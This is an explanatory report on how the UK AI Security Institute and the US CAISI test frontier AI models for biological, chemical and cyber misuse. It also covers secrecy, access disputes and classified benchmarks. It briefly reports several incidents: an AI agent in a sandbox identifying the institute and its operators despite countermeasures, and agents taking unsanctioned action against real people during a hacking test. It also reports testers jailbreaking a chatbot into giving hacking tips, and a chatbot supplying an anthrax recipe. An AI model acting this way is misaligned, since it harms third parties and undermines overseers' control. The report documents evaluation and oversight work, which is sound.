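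Dstl can also help choose what to ask about. The UK government's 2026 progress report on its *UK Biological Security Strategy* describes how Britain and four European partners found the toxin epibatidine in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and concluded that Russia had poisoned him with it. Porton Down most likely did the British share of that work. A threat model based only on the well-known nerve agents would have missed this poison. A laboratory that learns which poisons hostile states use can add them to the threat model before the public hears of the case.

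### The virus-recovery study

The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. Its best-known biological result concerns viral recovery, the process of recreating a live virus from scratch. Non-experts who used AI models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol, or workable experimental plan, than non-experts who had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute tested this in a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids and living material. That makes the result stronger than one from a written exam, since a plan can look right and still fail in the laboratory. How much stronger depends on how many of the protocols went to the laboratory and who carried them out.

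A ratio is hard to interpret without the rate it starts from. "Five times more likely" can also mean two things. It may refer to the chance of success, or to the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Researchers who compare two groups often report odds. The two readings are close when success is rare and far apart when it is common, as these made-up starting rates show:

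| Success rate with the internet only | With AI, if the chance rises fivefold | With AI, if the odds rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% | 36% |
| 40% | impossible | 77% |

In the first row, nine in ten people still fail with AI, and in the last row most succeed. The headline figure fits both.

The danger also depends on whether the person who writes a protocol can carry it out. Suppose that out of 100 people who want to recreate a virus, 10 can write a workable plan without AI, and 2 of those 10 have the manual skill to carry it out. With AI, 50 can write the plan. If manual skill is as common among the extra 40 as among the first 10, the number who could finish the job rises from 2 to 10. If the extra 40 have no laboratory experience, it stays at 2, and the danger does not increase even though five times as many people can write a plan.

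The institute's internal studies also found that beginners helped by an AI model "can succeed" at difficult laboratory work, though that wording gives no success rate. Models were significantly more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments, which is a large part of tacit knowledge. If a model can supply that knowledge, manual skill is less of a barrier, and the second version of the example looks too optimistic. AI may also cut the time needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that genetic engineers use to carry genes, from weeks to days. The institute concluded that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding", which is a fair and modest summary of these findings. Turning a virus in a dish into a weapon would still take further work.

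The fivefold figure is also hard to apply to a particular model because it comes from a comparison with the internet alone. That is the right baseline for judging how AI in general has changed the danger. But a company deciding whether to release another model needs to know what it would add to the models people can already use, which could be far less than a factor of five.

Transformer reports that models are also improving at chemical tasks, but it gives specific results only for biological ones. This is unfortunate because some of Dstl's longest experience is with chemical weapons.

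None of these experiments seems to need secret knowledge, since a university with a suitable laboratory and a good ethics committee could have run them. The secret part would be the reason for choosing viral recovery over some other step, and a judgment about how many real groups are stuck there. If Dstl advised on either, readers can check the published figure but not the private threat model behind it.

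The government uses the results. In July 2026 it was planning a second *Trends Report* to help develop policy on AI and biology, and was considering options for legislation to reduce the risks from AI's biological abilities.

### What developers hear and the public does not

In its research agenda, the institute says that "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. It lists three audiences for its findings: policymakers in Britain and allied countries (including the US government and national security partners), standards bodies, and AI companies. It tells the companies about worrying abilities in their models, weaknesses in their safeguards and ways to fix them. The New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

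In the anthrax test, for example, the newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons, so its users cannot know that it gave out the recipe. The institute shares such results with the company. In another case, its testers got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to provide hacking tips after about six hours' work. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, says companies try to fix the problems and report back.

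This exchange is much richer than the one between the NNSA and Anthropic. The institute's own staff discover methods of getting round safeguards, and a company can use these findings without knowing anything secret about weapons. It is less clear whether companies are told why a given answer is dangerous, or which steps Dstl thinks are hardest. The institute's researchers, in turn, don't receive information about how companies train their leading models.

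Some of this secrecy is justified. A company could train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and anyone could use a published method of breaking safeguards until the company fixed the weakness. Keeping methods from the models themselves is difficult. In April 2026 the institute reported that an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. The agent also inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

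The AI Security Institute publishes more openly than these limits might suggest. In 2026 it reported its own accident, in which AI agents in a routine hacking test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It then published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way. The accident report is evidence that the institute does not use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. On 26 October it also published two biological studies. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available protein models is an effective safeguard, though further training may undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild restricted biological tools from published papers. Both studies concern safeguards and tools, and reveal little about what real weapon makers find difficult.

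### Who can examine the rest

Members of Parliament can question the institute, but they can have difficulty getting it to appear. In July 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting as part of an inquiry into AI and work, which did not involve asking about secrets. Its chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The delay could simply have been due to poor organisation during a change of director and of government.

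An ordinary Commons committee would have been the wrong place to ask about classified contributions to AISI, because the body with routine access to classified material is the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, made up of MPs and peers. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it oversees GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, plus other government security work listed in a memorandum agreed with the prime minister. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the committee could ask what either of them gives to AISI. It is unclear whether its remit extends to the institute's own work or to what Dstl contributes. Even where the committee has access, the prime minister can require it to leave sensitive matters out of its published reports, so the public might learn little more than that the committee was satisfied.

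The Freedom of Information Act exempts any information GCHQ supplied to another public body, even if it is routine and unclassified. People outside government therefore cannot find out, for example, whether the AI Security Institute based its hacking scenarios on good intelligence or on an unchallenged guess.

### The objection to the turn towards defence

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, criticised the 2025 renaming. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to AI for defence, at a time when the big AI companies were announcing their own national security work. Khlaaf worries that the models are insecure, since attackers can exploit their flaws and may be able to extract sensitive training data. A body that tests them only superficially "under the banner of security"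 could end up certifying them as fit for military use. Khlaaf wants independent evaluation like that used for safety-critical systems, insulated from partnerships with industry.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to the institute's work. Its research agenda covers people misusing AI and AI systems escaping control, not approving models for the armed forces. Consulting Dstl about nerve agents doesn't in itself help the military deploy a chatbot. Still, the government could use the institute's results to support military deployment. If ministers can announce that AISI has tested a model, a defence buyer may conclude that the model is safe, whatever the test was for.

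Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer. The institute has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it relies on the companies' goodwill for early access to their models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It has taken some care over personal interests. For example, Hogarth, now its chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. The best evidence that the institute has resisted the incentive to be lenient is that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and has published some unflattering results about named companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results are harsher.

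The government's case for the security partnerships starts from its view that the threat is real and growing. In its July 2026 progress report, it said that hostile states and other actors "remain interested" in biological material for malicious purposes, and that new technology is giving people cheaper access to the skills for high-risk research. If that is true, a testing body that did not consult Porton Down would be ignoring the people who know most about the subject. Ministers also point to the institute's early access to new models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that very few organisations besides the institute had been given Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, before their release.

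Events in April 2026 provide some support for this. Six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the institute published its findings that the model was substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than anything it had tested before. That month ministers wrote to business leaders about the threat, and the head of the NCSC published a warning in the Financial Times, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The civilian test led to advice to companies within days, which depended on good relations between the institute and the NCSC, and at least as much on Anthropic's willingness to hand over the model.

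### The access dispute of autumn 2026

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The opposition politician Ed Davey raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons.

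The reason became clearer later that month. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 25 September 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

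That last claim is hard to reconcile with events in the spring, when the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos. American agencies may have tested Mythos first and then let Anthropic share it before its release. If so, they were already testing before the British, and the change in September was that British testing no longer took place before the launch.

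Anthropic appears to have complied. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The effect varied from model to model. Once a company puts a model on general sale, the institute can test it as any customer could. That is too late to influence the launch but soon enough to warn people. On 28 September it published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, so its work on American models had not stopped. Mythos 5.1 was a worse loss because only selected American organisations could use it, and the institute could not buy access. The institute needs no permission to test models that anyone can download. It has estimated that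 two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If it could test only downloadable models, its knowledge of what AI can do for an attacker would be out of date by about four to seven months.

Knowledge from Dstl or GCHQ cannot replace access to a new model. The institute can learn from them which step stops most attackers, but someone still has to test the model on that step. The institute had more money than its American counterpart, CAISI, and arguably closer ties to its own intelligence agencies, but it has no regulatory power. Companies give it access because it finds flaws they want to fix and because its approval is useful to them. These incentives are weak compared with a request from the White House.

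The ties to GCHQ may even have been a disadvantage. A model that is very good at finding holes in software is useful to a signals intelligence agency, so an American official who wanted to patch US systems first might hesitate to give it to a foreign institute whose staff include people from one. This is speculation. The official quoted by Politico didn't mention it, and Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence allies. But it fits the stated reason, and the concern would apply less to a purely academic tester.

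The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require it, and it is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has since given the institute a model before launch.

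On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Companies may decline the offer, so the institute's access to unreleased models remains voluntary. Burnham also had the institute publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The institute warned in the letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government has put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI, and the institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20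 meeting. Burnham also promised to pass a bill that would tighten security rules for hospitals, energy companies and data centres.

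## The TRAINS Taskforce and the US testing centre that stopped publishing

Britain hired AI researchers and former intelligence officials into one institute, while in the United States most people with secret knowledge stayed in their own departments. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, announced the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to bring them together to test new models, and became its chair. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body in the Commerce Department. CAISI has no weapons laboratories or intelligence officers of its own, so most of the secret knowledge in its tests has to come from the taskforce's other members.

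### What each member brings

The founding members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The Defense Department took part through the NSA and the office that runs the department's AI programmes. NIST promised that every member would lend its expertise, equipment and other resources, but did not specify what each would contribute to each test.

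The members' ordinary work suggests what each can contribute. The NSA can judge whether a hacking technique produced by a model is new. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps utilities and companies defend their networks, should know which weaknesses attackers have used. Three of the ten laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work for the NNSA and hold much of its weapons knowledge. NIST lists the other seven as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. The NIH can supply people who know how pathogens behave, though probably few secrets about weapons.

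A lab's membership in the taskforce doesn't guarantee that its weapons scientists will test a model. Pacific Northwest's two representatives were an applied research psychologist and the leader of the lab's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). People in such roles know how to run a test and can find a colleague with the right knowledge, but that colleague must still have a clearance, a need to know and enough free time.

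### How a joint test runs

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, gives the clearest public outline of a joint test. It announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios that both companies had signed updated versions (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). All of these agreements are voluntary.

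A company gives CAISI a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may join the testing, and they regularly comment on CAISI's work through TRAINS. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. CAISI then shares its findings with the company, which may change the model.

Testers ask for weaker safeguards because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, the tester learns about the safeguard but not about the underlying ability, which an attacker might reach with a cleverer prompt or a stolen copy. Testing a model without safeguards shows roughly the worst case. The score is therefore a poor measure of what an ordinary user could get from the finished product, and readers need to know which version CAISI tested.

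Giving the findings to the company is probably the hardest step. If a finding rests on a secret, someone has to write a version that uncleared engineers may read, and NIST's announcement does not describe how CAISI does this. The NNSA handled the problem by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs. For a hacking test, the equivalent might be an unexplained instruction to block one type of request.

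By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of leading models that had not been released. It may have evaluated some models more than once, so the number of models could be much smaller. Only a handful of the results became public.

The Commerce Department had removed the announcement within six days. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026). The department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. In June, *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (Rozen, Shakil and Acharya) also noted that the details had disappeared. The removal did not make the text secret, because NIST had also sent it out as an e-mail bulletin. Nothing suggests that the agreements themselves lapsed.

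The most likely explanation is a dispute inside the administration. In May, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, described a conflict between Commerce officials and national security aides over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models. One source called it a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* treats the missing announcement as part of the same dispute, though nobody has confirmed the link. Turnover among its directors left CAISI in a weak position. The former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns had reportedly lost the job after four days, and CyberScoop's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* later reported another departure, presumably that of Burns's successor, Chris Fall.

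### The October 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The quarrel was over the split between Commerce's unclassified tests and other agencies' classified ones, set out in the national security memorandum of October 2024. Commerce's tests covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models' ability to act on their own. The Biden administration told the NSA to develop rapid classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. It told the Energy Department to build facilities that could use Restricted Data and classified threat information, and to finish its first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

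Plans for classified chemical and biological tests were less advanced. Agencies had to draw up a roadmap, and the Energy Department had to set up a pilot project. Homeland Security was to help interpret the results, using its information about threats. The roadmap also had to cover safeguards to stop others from mistaking the tests for weapons research, because testing whether a model can help design a nerve agent can look like designing one.

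One rule connected the classified and unclassified work by requiring any agency that tested an AI system to share its results with Commerce's testers within 30 days, as far as the protection of secrets allowed. Commerce then passed serious warnings to the developer. While the rule was in force, CAISI could expect to receive the NSA's findings even if nobody at the NSA wanted to share them.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It rescinds and replaces the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance, so none of the old division remains as a presidential instruction, though parts of it continue on other grounds.

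| Task | Under the October 2024 memorandum | After June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests of models before release | Commerce, through what is now CAISI | CAISI, under its agreements with companies and the commerce secretary's instructions |
| Classified hacking tests | NSA | NSA, Treasury and CISA, under Executive Order 14409 |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy Department, mainly the NNSA | Nothing in Memorandum-11 |
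| Classified chemical and biological tests | A roadmap and a pilot project | Nothing in Memorandum-11 |
| Sharing results with Commerce's testers | Within 30 days | Nothing in Memorandum-11 |

The Energy Department can still test models for nuclear risks, and the NSA can still contact CAISI. But Memorandum-11 mentions neither Commerce nor CAISI, and Trump did not address it to the commerce secretary. A classified annex due in early September may fill some of the gaps, but most people interested in it will not be allowed to read it.

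Memorandum-11 mainly concerns AI that the government itself uses. It gave the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing such systems. Officials would review the methods before publishing any of them. The memorandum also provides for an AI test range and for joint red-teaming with willing companies, to help protect their technology from theft. Testing whether an army's chatbot is reliable and does what commanders intend is different from testing whether it would help a terrorist. The Biden administration had kept the two kinds of testing apart, with a separate process for systems that agencies wanted to buy.

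The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by saying that the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces too dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns misuse testing or explains why the NSA should no longer have to share its test results with Commerce. The requirement may simply have been dropped along with the rest of the document.

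Two former officials disagree about how much changed (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a move from voluntary testing through a civilian body to testing inside the national security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, but he is writing mostly about accountability for the military's use of AI, where the two memoranda are similar. On testing, Nguyen has the better case, though the new in-house tests do not cover everything the old ones did.

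### National laboratories and AI companies outside the taskforce

The laboratories can also work with AI companies directly. OpenAI and Los Alamos announced in 2024 that they would jointly evaluate how AI models could help people with biological laboratory work. This involves fewer intermediaries, because scientists who know the experiments can watch the model at work and talk to the people who built it. However, other agencies learn the results only if one of the two partners tells them, and since June 2026 no public rule has required the laboratory to do so.

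Los Alamos also runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer to speed up national security research. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports such partnerships but warns about their security. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, but much of the surrounding research happens on less protected computers, where a spy looking for a company's AI secrets might also find information closely related to nuclear work.

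Wentz also worries that American officials who find a Chinese hacker on such a computer may be unable to tell whether the target was a company's model or the nuclear stockpile, and may respond as if it were the stockpile. Hackers may also avoid the laboratories and break into a partner with weaker defences. Wentz points to Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China, which used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach valuable data elsewhere.

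Wentz gives no example of anyone reaching a laboratory's secrets by this route, so the danger is hard to estimate. It is probably greatest for the kind of testing that CAISI does, because a model without safeguards is worth more to a thief than the version on sale, and holding one for a biology test makes a laboratory a better target. That is a reason to keep such models in classified facilities, though fewer scientists could work with them there.

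### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, four days after Trump signed Memorandum-11, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies, but not publish its findings.

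The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House did not confirm this, and its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

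A concern about misuse could justify leaving out a good deal, such as the prompts that got past a safeguard or the software flaws that a model found, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a table of test scores. The need to set up a new process could justify pausing publication for some weeks, so that two parts of the government didn't publish conflicting results about the same model. Neither reason supports stopping all publication indefinitely.

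As reported, the instruction also did not classify anything, so the rules that limit classification and let cleared colleagues challenge it did not apply. Withholding an unclassified report can therefore be harder to challenge than classifying one, although a journalist could still request the unclassified report under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What readers could do with the DeepSeek evaluation

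CAISI had published one of its best-known reports on 1 May, less than six weeks before the news of the halt. It evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download. According to Digital Today, CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five areas and combined the results into one measure of overall ability. The closest American model on that measure was OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro in April 2026, so CAISI put it about eight months behind.

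V4 Pro was also the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had assessed, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. It scored some 200 points above an earlier rival, Kimi K2.5. Readers could compare such results with older ones. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. With a series of reports, rather than a single one, companies and foreign governments can see how quickly Chinese developers are moving.

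Because CAISI had explained how it got the figure of eight months, outsiders could also object to it. An average over five areas can hide large differences. If V4 Pro were four months behind in hacking and nine months behind in each of the other four areas, the average would still be eight:

(4 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9) ÷ 5 = 8

Those numbers are invented, but something similar may be true. The British institute estimated that V4 Pro was only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. A bank deciding how fast to repair its software should plan around the British figure. The two estimates are compatible, and people could compare them only because both bodies published their work.

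The comparison also depends on release dates. CAISI has tested American models before they went on sale, so it probably knows that the best models in American laboratories were more than eight months ahead. The published gap is useful to a company choosing between products, but it understates the lead that matters to an official worried about the race with China.

A more political objection is that CAISI has a stake in the answer. Part of its job is to keep the government informed about international competition in AI, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Commerce officials would presumably have preferred a report that put the Chinese model behind to one that put it level. This is not evidence that CAISI chose its benchmarks to get that result, but readers who suspect it did can look at the nine benchmarks, run others on the downloaded model and see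 whether the gap holds, all without a security clearance.

### Senator Budd's letter and a partial return

Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. His office released the letter on 30 June as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask the administration to take work from it. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and CAISI to publish "to the extent possible".

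The request was modest, and an administration that cares about competition with China should have found it easy to grant. Budd's examples were all Chinese models, however, and his argument for publishing results about American ones is weaker. He wrote that leading companies benefit from outside evaluation, but CAISI can give them that privately. The stronger reason to publish results about an American model is that its customers, and the people it might harm, have no other way to learn what the government found.

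Reports on Chinese models resumed within weeks. In July CAISI issued a 21-page assessment comparing GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, with earlier American and Chinese models. On 23 July NIST (2026) released a report on Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model, and updated it in August. The report, which also describes the limits of the test, found that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

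The evidence came from a simulated attack called TLO. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the best two American or other closed models that CAISI had tested completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for K3's success rate is 0.3% to 45%, and for the model with seven successes it is 35% to 93%. The results are good evidence that K3 is less reliable than the best model, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

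An unreliable attacker may still be dangerous, because it can try again. At a true success rate of 10%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Defenders could stop a real attacker before it made ten attempts, but TLO had no defenders. The simulation also imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a path to the target that was put there deliberately. NIST published all of these limitations, so readers can judge how far to trust the headline result.

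Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, used the report in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, quoting a joint British and American finding that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. He also complained that CAISI was no longer publishing its results. That was already out of date for CAISI's work as a whole, but it fits the evaluations of American models, for which there is no sign of a public report since June.

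CAISI may have slowed its publishing again in the autumn. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a tiny office with no permanent leader and said it had stopped publishing its research. The article also said CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House. Either ABC News was not counting the summer's reports, or CAISI had published nothing similar since.

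Resuming publication only in part can mislead readers in a way that a complete halt does not. If officials release the reports in which Chinese models look weak or unsafe and withhold those on American models, the overall picture may be misleading even if each published report is accurate. Readers cannot correct for this because they don't know the results of the unpublished evaluations. White House control over the staff makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion of selective publication, whether or not anyone there has blocked a report.

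### DualChem and the new name

CAISI continued to work publicly on test methods. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models, announced DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership it formed with the institute in February 2025. DualChem consists of 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. According to FedScoop, older benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that either an honest chemist or a poisoner might ask.

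Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on each score is roughly four percentage points, so the gap between a typical model and the best is real. The uplift is less clear because it depends on how a beginner would score without the model. A typical model adds little if a beginner with a search engine would get 45% right, but a great deal if the beginner would get 10%.

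The models were worse at judging risk than at answering chemistry questions. Their ratings of a question's danger often differed from the experts', and they usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could serve a harmful purpose. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected. This finding is probably more useful to developers than the accuracy scores, because it concerns safeguards they can change.

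The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy. That choice may have reflected classified information about who is interested in chemical weapons, or it may just have filled a gap in the available tests. Nothing in Scale's account suggests that secret knowledge went into the questions. Scale has kept the test data private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. As a result, outside chemists can discuss the results but cannot check whether the questions are good.

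The government partner, which companies knew as CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. FedScoop called it "recently renamed". The change is official, and NIST now uses the new initials on its website. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the new name follows a wider switch by the federal government from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

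On 24 November the office asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which involves comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft in the new vocabulary. The White House will decide whether the public sees the results when the office applies the method to the next American model.

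## The classified cyber benchmark of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before it was reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. The order gives the NSA the final decision on which AI models are dangerously good at hacking, and it classifies the test. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic wrote the threshold and the NNSA supplied the tests. Under the order, the government sets the threshold and supplies the tests, and a developer may never learn what the threshold is.

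### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework to go with it. The Defense Department was to act through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA, its cyber defence agency. The three had to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, but did not have to follow its advice.

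A benchmark is a set of tasks with rules for scoring a model's attempts at them. This one assesses "advanced cyber capabilities", and the whole benchmarking process is classified. It must include a threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. Commerce is not among those consulted. The wording is not entirely clear on whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also judges each model against it. Commentators have assumed both, and the order names nobody else to judge the models.

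The government may share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not specify when sharing is appropriate, so a company might learn its score, only the verdict, or nothing.

After the government decides whether a model is covered, the next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer can help choose. The order describes these partners only by their purpose, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A separate passage mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

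The 30 days run until the model's release to the developer's partners, which news reports often confuse with its public release. If a developer hands over a finished model on 1 September, its partners could have it on 1 October, but everyone else would have to wait until the partners' head start ended. The order doesn't limit how long that head start can last.

An earlier version of the order had a 90-day period. Hours before the planned ceremony, Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, the White House adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. His claim is plausible if a developer spends the same month on its own final tests and the partners' head start is short.

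Section 3 ends with a provision that it may not be read as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This provision applies only to Section 3 and does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two Claude models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and it provides no appeal process or complaints body for a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model.

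### The unpublished framework

The White House met its deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports the official's explanation that the White House did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

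Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft of the framework when officials went through it with a larger group on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that this group included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and various smaller companies. Outsiders have learned about the framework from people briefed on those meetings.

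According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition fits oddly with the order, which defines a covered model as one that passes a threshold of hacking ability. Either the benchmark alone determines which models are covered and the added terms have no effect, or officials can use those terms to include a model that does not pass the threshold or exclude one that does.

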